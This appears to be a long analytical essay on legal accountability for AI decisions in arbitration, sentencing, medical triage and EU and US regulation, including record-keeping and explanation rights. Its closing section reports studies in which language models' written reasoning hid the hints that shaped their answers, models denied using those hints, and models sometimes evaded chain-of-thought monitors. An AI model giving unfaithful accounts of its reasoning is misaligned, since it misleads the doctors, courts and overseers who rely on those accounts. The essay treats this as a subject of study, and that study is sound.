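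Both sides must consent to the AI process, which may greatly limit its use. If each side would accept it in 30% of disputes, independently of the other, both would accept it in only 9%. The true share may be lower, because a contractor who benefits from delay will want to refuse when the subcontractor wants a quick decision. The AAA has since introduced a simulator that gives one side a non-binding prediction, partly to make lawyers more comfortable with the technology.

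This slow start counts against the claim that responsibility is the main limit on such systems. The AAA supplied a human arbitrator to take responsibility for every award, but parties still did not use the system. They may have doubted its accuracy, distrusted it for other reasons, or not wanted to go first.

The AAA hopes to extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. Consent would mean less in those disputes. Two construction companies can negotiate how to settle their disputes, but a phone company could put the AI process in its standard terms, and most customers would agree without reading them. The AAA should therefore require new consent from consumers and employees after a dispute arises.

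### Challenging an award

An American court will not set aside an arbitration award just because the arbitrator got the law or the facts wrong. The Federal Arbitration Act allows challenges on narrow grounds, such as fraud, bias, refusing to hear important evidence, or exceeding the powers the parties granted. The subcontractor could argue that an arbitrator who signed the software's draft without reading it had exceeded those powers, because both sides had agreed to human review. Bloomberg Government describes *LaPaglia v. Valve* as the first case to ask a court whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has outsourced the job.

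The AAA's process would make such an argument hard to prove. The parties never see the draft award, so they can't tell how much the arbitrator changed. They also agree not to call the arbitrator or AAA staff to testify, and they cannot hold either liable. Ordinary arbitrators have similar protection, which helps them decide without fear of the losing side. But parties have more reason to ask what an arbitrator contributed when software wrote the first draft. The AAA could keep the draft, the arbitrator's edits and a record of the time spent, and release them to a judge if a party had good grounds for a challenge.

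A Quebec court has already annulled an arbitral award because the arbitrator improperly delegated his decision to AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes the dispute, which was unconnected with the AAA and concerned C$1,225,000 that a health authority allegedly owed. The arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late, but every legal source he cited was fictitious. In April 2026 the court held that an error of law was not enough to annul the award, but that the delegation was. It inferred the delegation from the fake sources, without expert evidence.

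The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, gave Global Arbitration Review a different account, saying he had written the decision himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he did not check. If so, the software did not decide the case, but some of the published reasons played no part in his decision. The annulment still seems right, because the losing side can't properly judge or challenge a decision without being given the real reasons for it. The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI, and Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that an award may stand if the arbitrator used AI only in a minor way.

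The same facts might lead to a different result elsewhere. In England the losing side would also have to show that the arbitrator might well have reached a different conclusion without the fake sources. French law requires an arbitrator to be a natural person, so a party there could challenge an award that software had in effect decided, even if the award contained no mistakes.

### Why a court needs a judge

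People choose arbitration, at least in principle. A criminal defendant does not choose the court, which can send him to prison.

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision, mentioning that COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, had rated him a high risk. The program's maker treated its method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how it had weighed his answers and criminal record.

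In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, noting that Loomis could check the information that went into the score and that the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But the court ruled that a score may not determine a sentence, and that a judge who considers one must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain scores must also warn judges about the scores' weaknesses, including that they are based on data about groups and may rate minority offenders as riskier than they are.

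Those limits do not fully solve the problem. The score was unnecessary if Loomis would have received the same sentence without it, and if it had added a year, nobody could have explained to him why. Publishing the formula would have let him argue that it weighed something unfairly, and testing the program on thousands of past offenders would have shown how often its predictions came true. But a judge would still have to decide, on legal and moral grounds, whether a higher risk of reoffending justifies a longer sentence.

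In July 2025, two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Neals's ruling contained invented quotations and misreported the results of earlier cases. Wingate's named people who were not parties to the lawsuit. At first Wingate called the errors clerical and declined to explain them. In October, after Senator Charles Grassley asked questions, the judges acknowledged that an intern had used ChatGPT for Neals's ruling and a clerk had used Perplexity for Wingate's. Both drafts had gone out without the usual review.

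Better software or a careful check of the drafts would probably have prevented these errors. The lawyers who noticed the errors could object because the rulings were public and gave reasons, and the judges had the authority to withdraw the rulings. But the judges faced less risk of punishment than a lawyer would have, because Rule 11 does not apply to judges and people generally can't sue them for damages over a ruling. A judge answers for a ruling mainly by giving reasons that the parties can read, and a higher court can overturn the ruling.

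There would be an argument for keeping human judges even if software never invented a case and higher courts overturned its decisions less often than judges' decisions. The law often allows several defensible results, and someone who never agreed to the process is entitled to know why the court chose the one that hurts them. A higher court also needs the real reasons to review that choice. A language model can write a persuasive judgment for either side, so a persuasive judgment does not prove that the stated reasons produced the result. Judges can't prove this either, but they are public officials who have sworn to decide according to law and can be removed for misconduct.

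Juries are the best counterexample, since they can convict someone of murder without giving reasons. However, they mostly decide questions of fact, such as whether the defendant fired the gun. In many systems, the judge who then chooses the sentence has to explain it. This suggests that officials most need to give reasons where the law leaves them a choice, and less so where the dispute is about what happened. Whether a contractor approved extra work in writing is a question of fact, and if software answered it more accurately than a judge, there would be a strong case for letting the software decide it first.

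The loser would still need an easy way to reach a human judge. If software decided 1,000 small debt disputes and 10% of the losers asked for a new hearing, judges would hear 100 cases instead of 1,000. But as with insurance denials, a low appeal rate would not prove that the other 900 decisions were right, so judges should also rehear a random sample of them.

Canadian judicial guidelines forbid judges from delegating any decision to software, and European law treats AI that helps courts decide cases as high-risk. A complete ban on delegation makes sense for sentencing but is harder to defend for small debts. If a customer ignores a plumber's claim for a small debt, an English court can already enter a default judgment without a judge considering who is right. The customer can then ask a judge to set it aside.

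## The records that European law requires

The Quebec judge had to infer from fictitious sources that software had decided the health authority's case, and the arbitrator denies this. A record of what the arbitrator asked the software, what it produced and when could have settled the question. The European Union's AI Act will require many medical and judicial systems to keep records that make decisions traceable, meaning that someone can reconstruct how a person or system reached them. The revised Product Liability Directive helps injured people obtain a maker's records, and withholding them can count against the maker. The directive applies from 9 December 2026, but the AI Act's record-keeping duties start a year later at the earliest.

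### Which systems count as high-risk

The duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Medical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. This category includes most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, such as the program that cleared the woman's chest X-ray. It generally excludes software that types up a doctor's notes.

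Annex III of the Act lists other high-risk uses, including triage of emergency patients, public authorities' decisions on who is eligible for healthcare, and the pricing of health insurance. The list does not clearly cover software that private insurers use to refuse claims, such as Cigna's.

In the courts, a system is high-risk if it helps a judge to research facts and law or to apply the law to a case. This also covers similar uses in arbitration, so a system like the American Arbitration Association's would probably qualify in the EU. A lawyer's research tool would not qualify, although lawyers' tools have produced far more fake citations than judges' have. A maker can also avoid the high-risk label by documenting that its system performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. A system that summarises case files might avoid the label this way, but one that drafts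 the award should not.

Triage and judicial systems were originally due to comply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the Commission proposed in late 2025, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and the date for medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation did not change the wording of the five duties described below, but it requires the Commission to decide by August 2027 where makers of medical devices can skip some of the Act's requirements because other laws protect patients equally well.

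Some older systems may be exempt for much longer. If a maker has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the starting date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. The only exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Makers therefore have a reason to launch early and then delay major improvements.

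### The duties, from logging to supervision

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. As aai-institute's *Record-keeping* points out, the Act does not specify which data to record. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the only list of minimum contents applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. BAUER GROUP's draft compliance guide, *Record-Keeping*, wrongly presents that list as a general requirement. A hospital that wants a particular field in the log should therefore write it into the purchase contract.

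Article 13 requires the maker's instructions to state what the system is for, how accurate it was in tests, what circumstances could make it dangerous and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. They must also explain how to collect and interpret the logs. If HeartWise had sold its heart screening under these rules, and had meant it for people in their fifties, the instructions would have had to say so. The clinic could then hardly have claimed it didn't know the programme was wrong for a man of 29.

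Under Article 14, the maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. The oversight has to suit the risk and the system's autonomy, but nobody has to approve every output, so the Act does not forbid an autonomous system that reads X-rays. The Act also does not guarantee that overseers will catch the system's mistakes, and the mammography experiments suggest they will often miss them.

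Article 19 requires the maker to keep any logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Hospitals and other users have the same minimum under Article 26. The woman with the missed tumour learned of it after fourteen months, so if the maker and the hospital had kept the logs for only six, the record of her X-ray would have disappeared eight months earlier. She could argue that six months does not suit the purpose of software that looks for cancer, but no court has yet interpreted that requirement. Makers must keep their technical documentation for ten years, so she might still learn how they built the system, but not what it did with her X-ray.

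Article 26 also requires users to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it is dangerous. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and check that any input data they control is relevant and representative. Regulators can fine makers and users up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but none of that money goes to the patient.

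### Compensation, and what missing records prove

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and holds its maker strictly liable for injuries caused by a defect. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from 9 December. Products already on sale remain under the 1985 rules, though a substantial modification may bring them under the new ones.

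The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will be strictly liable for harm to people but not for lost money. The directive therefore protects patients much more than lawyers' clients. Someone whose claim fails because legal software missed a deadline has usually lost only money, and has to rely on contract or negligence law. A maker cannot use its terms of service to limit its liability to an injured person, so a damages cap like Doctronic's would not limit a claim under the directive.

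The patient still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. Chambers' *Defective by Design* notes that makers usually know far more about their products than the people they injure, which has long made such claims difficult. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form, in which case millions of raw log lines would not be enough. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, this may mean compiling a clear account instead of handing over documents as they are.

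The directive also contains presumptions, which the maker can try to rebut. A court must presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the product is defective and the harm is typical of the defect, the court must presume that one caused the other. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works to qualify for this lower standard. The difference is large in Germany, where a judge normally has to be fully convinced.

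None of these rules makes a missing log proof of a defect. If the maker has the log and withholds it, the court must presume a defect. If the maker lawfully deleted the log after six months, it has nothing to disclose, and that presumption probably does not apply. The patient could still argue that the missing log makes proof excessively difficult. If the system could never produce logs, she could argue that it broke a safety rule, but only once the AI Act's duties apply to it. The maker would reply that logs help to investigate injuries, not prevent them. She could fairly answer that Article 12 requires logs partly so that people can spot dangerous situations.

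She may also be unable to get the log through the disclosure rule, which covers only evidence that the defendant has. If she sues the maker and the hospital holds the log, she would have to rely on national rules of procedure to get it from the hospital.

The maker has one defence that resembles Matthias's argument about machines that learn: it does not have to pay if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This is harder to establish than Matthias's argument might suggest, because showing that the maker itself failed to foresee the error is not enough. If testing on more patients would have revealed the problem, the defence should fail. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, while Germany is keeping it.

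### Late national laws and a withdrawn directive

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and many countries are late. By Reed Smith's count in about August 2026, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken only first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to a party press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet introduced a bill in parliament. People generally cannot enforce an unimplemented directive against a private company, so an injured Austrian may have to rely on the old law in the meantime.

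The national laws also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions easier to trigger there. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that a business group has asked the Commission to explain how courts should apply the presumptions.

These delays may allow a partial test of the claim that unsettled responsibility slows adoption. Researchers could compare hospitals in countries where the new law clearly makes the maker liable with hospitals elsewhere. The comparison would be imperfect because makers may raise prices or avoid those countries, and hospitals remain liable for their own negligence.

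A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped with claims against careless hospitals. It would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims (Council of the EU, 2024), but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. That does not answer their complaint, because the Act does not compensate anyone and its high-risk duties are not yet in force. People injured by defective software already have the Product Liability Directive, so new rules would matter most to people harmed by the careless use of software that is not defective, and to those who lost only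 money.

### A log entry for one triage decision

Suppose that in March 2029 a woman of 61 arrives at an emergency department with nausea and an aching jaw. Software recommends how soon a doctor should see her, from level 1 (immediately) to level 5, and a nurse confirms or changes the level. The software suggests level 4 and the nurse accepts. About an hour and a half later, the woman has a heart attack in the waiting room. A good log entry might look like this:

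| Field | Entry | Question about fault | Unanswerable without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | 4.2.1, hospital settings of 12 February | Had the maker already fixed this fault in a newer version? | Which software an expert should test |
| Inputs | Age 61, nausea, jaw pain, pulse 104; medical history failed to load | Did the software have the facts it needed? | Whether missing data or a bad model caused the error |
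| Output | Level 4, can wait two hours | Was the advice wrong? | Whether the nurse followed the software or overrode it |
| Confidence | Level 4, 58%; level 2, 31%; others, 11% | Should the system have asked for a closer look? | Whether the case looked doubtful at the time |
| What the nurse saw | "Level 4", with no confidence figure or warning | Did she have a reason to object? | Whether the nurse or the screen's designer is more to blame |
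| Action taken | Accepted, no comment | Did a person make the final decision? | Whether the level took effect without her |
| Time | Output 21:03:10, accepted 21:03:19 | Did she have time to check? | How long the patient waited after the decision |
| Later changes | Doctor changed level to 1 at 22:41; original entry kept | How quickly did anyone correct the mistake? | Whether someone rewrote the record afterwards |

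This entry shifts much of the blame away from the nurse. The software gave level 2 a substantial probability and did not have the patient's history, but the screen showed neither fact. Whoever designed the screen or switched off the warnings is more responsible than she is. If the entry left out what she saw, she would look careless for accepting a doubtful recommendation in nine seconds. A log that omits what the user saw can therefore create a moral crumple zone.

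The confidence figures also need checking against the maker's test results, which should show whether about 58% of patients with similar scores belong at level 4. The figures are meaningful only if they do. The entry also cannot show whether a doctor was free at 21:03. If every doctor was busy with sicker patients until 22:30, assigning her the right level might not have saved her.

Article 12 does not clearly require all eight fields. The maker's software would probably record the first four, but what the nurse's screen showed and how she responded may be recorded in a hospital record system made by a different company. Someone has to link the two systems and synchronize their clocks, and the hospital is in the best position to insist on this.

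### Updated models and agents

A version number is useful only if someone can still run that version. Under the directive, a patient generally has ten years from the product's release to bring a claim, and up to 25 if an injury is slow to appear. A maker that updates its software every two weeks will release about 260 versions in ten years. It can store its own versions, but if it builds on another company's language model, that company may withdraw the model. The amended AI Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the supplier will provide, with fines for breaches. Makers should use these agreements to secure access to old versions of the model.

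Januschewsky notes that the maker can be liable for missing security updates as well as faulty updates for as long as it controls the software.

Agents are harder to trace because one task can involve dozens of steps. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025) describes a step as y = a(C), where the agent performs an action a on its current context C and produces an output y. The action might be reasoning, using a tool or checking earlier work. The agent then updates its context, often by summarising the earlier steps, and begins the next step. To make a task traceable, a log has to preserve both the context and the output at each step.

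Suppose an agent prepares a patient's discharge from hospital. It reads her record, summarises it, looks up treatment guidelines and prescribes amoxicillin, a form of penicillin, but the summary omitted her penicillin allergy. If the log contains only the prescription, the agent seems to have overlooked the allergy or failed to identify amoxicillin as a penicillin. A log of the agent's context at every step would show that the allergy was in the record but missing from the summary, so the maker would know to fix the summaries.

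If each step in such a log has a 99% chance of being recorded completely, independently of the others, a 40-step task has only a 67% chance of leaving no gaps. Some agents also carry memories from one task to the next, as Zhao and colleagues describe, so an error may originate in work the agent did for an earlier patient. The log should therefore include the agent's memory at the start of the task.

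### Privacy, cost and causes

The more a log contains, the more harm a leak can do. Complete triage logs would hold thousands of people's symptoms and medical histories, and European privacy law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. The European Union confirmed in its 2026 amendments that this law still applies to data processed under the AI Act. A hospital could reduce the conflict by storing each log entry in the patient's medical record, which German doctors, for example, must already keep for ten years after treatment, and the maker could receive a copy without the patient's name. The nurse also has an interest in what the log records, since managers could use the nine seconds to judge how fast she works.

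Storing records would cost far less than the staff time needed to reconstruct disputed decisions. An emergency department that handles 80,000 patients a year would need 1.6 gigabytes if it kept one 20-kilobyte entry per patient. An agent that saved 400 kilobytes at each of 40 steps would produce 16 megabytes per task, or 1.28 terabytes a year at one task per patient. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing that would cost about $300 a year. If 50 patients a year disputed a decision and an engineer took two days to reconstruct each one, the work would take 100 days a year.

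A complete log records what happened but doesn't establish why. The triage entry shows that the patient's history failed to load and that the software chose the wrong level, but the software might have chosen wrongly even with the history. Tools meant to explain a model's output may not establish the cause either. İlgen, Tolias and colleagues point out in *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) that many explanation methods describe correlations the model has learned, not biological mechanisms. Different methods can also identify different inputs as important to the same prediction.

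With a good log, an expert could test the cause more directly by running version 4.2.1 again with the same inputs and the missing history restored. If the software's answers vary by chance, the expert could run it 100 times with the history and 100 times without. If it chose level 2 in 85 of the runs with the history and 10 of the runs without, the failed lookup very probably caused the error. The court would then have a good answer about cause without knowing how the model weighed her symptoms. Whether doctors and patients are entitled to an explanation of that weighing is a separate question.

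## Whether a doctor or a patient must be able to see the reasons

Running the triage software again could show that a missing medical history caused its mistake, but not how it weighed the woman's symptoms. American law addresses such reasons mainly for the doctor's benefit, and exempts some software from regulation if a doctor can review the basis for its advice. European law gives certain people a right to an explanation of decisions about them. Both approaches work only if the explanation is accurate and the recipient can use it.

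### The American test for software that advises doctors

In 2016 Congress excluded some software from the legal definition of a medical device, so its makers do not need the FDA's permission to sell it. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
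3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about a patient.

An autonomous system cannot qualify, because the exemption depends on a professional making the decision. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how an assistive system can meet the fourth criterion. The maker should describe in plain language which patients the software is for, what information it uses, and how the maker developed and tested it. The software should also point out missing data, which the triage nurse's screen did not do. But emergency triage software could not use the exemption anyway, because the FDA reasons that people making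 urgent decisions have too little time to review the advice and are more prone to automation bias.

One of the FDA's examples of exempt software lists treatments for kidney failure. It identifies the clinical guideline it follows, shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria, and indicates whether any expected information was missing, so a doctor can check each step. By contrast, a tool that suggests what to do after a mammogram is a device, although it uses only the radiologist's report and not the images. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It fails only the fourth criterion, because the doctor cannot find out exactly which information it used, how varied those cases were, or which factors most influenced its suggestions.

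The maker of the mammogram tool can therefore either disclose more or accept regulation as a device. In effect, the law lets a doctor's review replace the FDA's. Makers of software that reads images do not have that choice, because their software fails the first criterion however well they explain its output. The program that cleared the woman's chest X-ray would be a device, and these criteria would not require its maker to give her radiologist any reasons.

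The FDA relaxed its position in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had required software to offer a list of options, even when only one made sense. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency will now choose not to regulate software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software might, for example, recommend a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. According to Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, the new policy can cover software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not if it predicts that risk for the next 24 hours.

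The National Law Review points out that the FDA had defended some of the stricter positions only a year earlier, when it rejected a petition against the 2022 guidance. The change makes the fourth criterion more important, because a doctor who receives one recommendation can accept it without having to choose from a list.

The FDA's new guidance lists AI among the methods that makers should summarise for doctors, so Covington is slightly unfair to call it silent on AI. But the guidance does not explain how a medical chatbot could meet the criteria. In August the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper does not settle when such software counts as a device. The FDA's web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative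 AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper proposes no change of policy. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

According to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026), groups representing hospitals and doctors responded that makers are best equipped to evaluate these devices. If they are right, exempting similar software on the ground that a doctor can evaluate its advice is risky.

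### The European right to an explanation

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. A person subject to such a decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. In the *SCHUFA* case, a German credit agency gave a lender a poor score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. The agency said it only supplied information and the lender made the decision, much as HeartWise said it only supplied reports to doctors. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

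A patient could try to extend that reasoning to medicine. If radiologists sign almost everything their software produces, she could argue that the software's output is the real decision. Courts have not settled how far the ruling applies beyond credit scores.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Giving her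 the algorithm is not enough, because she could not be expected to understand it.

Suppose the company told her that she would have passed with one fewer change of address. If it had recorded an address where she never lived, she could prove that the decision was based on a mistake. This kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, can be accurate even if nobody understands the whole model. It can also mislead, because several changes might each have reversed the decision, and a company could mention a recent move but leave out a factor it would be more embarrassed to admit using, such as her postcode.

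A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU also ruled that national law may not set a general rule excluding trade secrets from disclosure. Eric Loomis had no such procedure when he challenged his risk score in Wisconsin.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from whoever uses certain high-risk systems. It applies if a decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision need not be fully automated, so the patient would still have this right even though the triage nurse clicked to accept the recommendation. A hospital could probably comply by telling the patient that the software recommended level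 4 without having her medical history and that the nurse accepted it, without explaining how the model works.

However, Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage and assistance to judges. It does not cover software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The woman with the missed tumour therefore could not use Article 86, although she needs an explanation at least as much as the triage patient does. She might still have a claim under the GDPR, especially if no radiologist looked at her film. The rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk now start in December 2027, so the right will probably have little effect before then.

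### The dispute over black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that people should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She reasons that a separate explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, it could replace the model. She also says that simple models are often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age and criminal record. One of her examples predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three previous offences. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, the program that scored Loomis.

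The best reply to Rudin is that understanding a model may not make people better at checking it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had about 3,800 people predict apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see the inner workings of a simple model were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Rudin's argument is also weaker for X-rays, where the raw data are millions of pixels. She has helped develop image models that compare parts of a picture with examples from their training, but a doctor still has to judge whether the resemblance matters.

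Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that accuracy matters more than explanation in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Many treatments that seemed to make sense in theory turned out to be useless or harmful. London therefore calls for careful tests of how well a system performs a specific task.

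An example from pneumonia care shows the danger in this approach. Caruana and colleagues' *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) describes how models trained on hospital records learned that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Asthma is in fact dangerous for these patients, but they had done well because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home might have sent home the people who most needed treatment. The model could have scored well on past records, and doctors noticed the problem because they could read what an interpretable version had learned. London can rightly answer that a trial of the model in actual use would also have exposed the problem, but patients would have been harmed in the process.

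*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), by Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, criticises the explanations themselves. A common kind is a heat map, which colours the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the software. If the map highlights part of a lung, the doctor still doesn't know whether the software responded to a tumour, a rib or the edge of the heart. Doctors tend to assume that it responded to what they would have looked for. The paper recommends thorough testing instead of relying on such maps for individual patients.

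Critics of Ghassemi and her colleagues can point out that heat maps help find a model's faults across many images. *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) used them to show that some models relied on text markers and other features outside the lungs. Those models did well on images from the hospitals that supplied their training data and worse on images from other hospitals. Ghassemi and her colleagues accept this use, so the dispute is mainly about whether to show such explanations to a doctor who is treating a patient.

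Rudin's advice seems right for a risk score based on a dozen facts, because a hospital loses little by choosing a model that its staff can read. An equally accurate interpretable model may not exist for X-rays, so London's demand for evidence from trials is more practical there. The American exemption largely follows this division. It excludes software that analyzes images and requires reviewable reasons from other software, but it does not require proof that doctors who can review the reasons will catch mistakes.

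### Whether explanations help doctors reject bad advice

Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients who had breathing failure, using written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians got 73% of the diagnoses right. The AI advice came from either an ordinary model or a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia because a patient was 80 or older. Some clinicians also saw heat maps. The table shows how the advice changed the clinicians' accuracy, in percentage points.

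| AI advice | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps reduced the 11-point drop caused by the biased model by only about two points, and that difference could easily be chance. The maps should have made the bias easier to spot, because they often highlighted parts of the image irrelevant to the diagnosis. But two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that AI models could be biased in this way.

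An explanation can make bad advice more persuasive. In *How Machine-Learning Recommendations Influence Clinician Treatment Selections* (2021), Jacobs and colleagues gave 220 clinicians recommendations about antidepressants. When a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose worse treatments than they did without help.

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) compared two ways of explaining an AI's advice to 220 physicians reading chest X-rays. A local explanation marked the relevant part of the patient's own image, while a global one showed similar images from past cases. Physicians given local explanations were more accurate when the advice was right (93% against 85%), but both groups did badly when it was wrong (24% and 26%). Local explanations also led physicians to accept the advice more quickly, whether or not it was right.

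These experiments used invented or selected cases, and doctors might be more careful with real patients. The experiments also mostly tested explanations that a doctor could not verify. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations help people do better than either they or the AI would alone only when they make the answer easier to check. Legal citations do this, and so does the FDA's kidney example, since the doctor can open the guideline. A coloured patch on an X-ray shows the radiologist where to look, but she still has to decide what the patch contains.

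### Whether a language model's reasoning is its real reason

Language models can write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences, but that reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

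In a hospital, a similar hint might be an earlier doctor's note suggesting a diagnosis. A model could adopt the diagnosis because of the note and then justify it from the patient's symptoms. A doctor reading the justification would think she had a second opinion, when the model had mostly repeated the first.

Another Anthropic paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), compared a model's account of its method with its internal calculations. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum and separately working out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one, which was not the calculation it had used.

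Asking a model directly about its reasons may not help either. *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (Walden, 2026) reports that models often denied relying on a hint when researchers asked them about it, even though tests showed that they had used it. "Lie" may be too strong, since a false statement does not establish an intention to deceive, but such a denial would still mislead a doctor or a court.

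A model's written reasoning is more informative when the problem is hard. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, 2025) found that models had difficulty hiding their aims when a task was so complex that they needed to write down intermediate steps. The written steps of a long drug-dose calculation are therefore more likely to reveal an error than those of a quick diagnosis. These studies mostly tested models from 2025, and the reasoning of newer models may be more faithful, but a hospital would need to test that for its own model and tasks.

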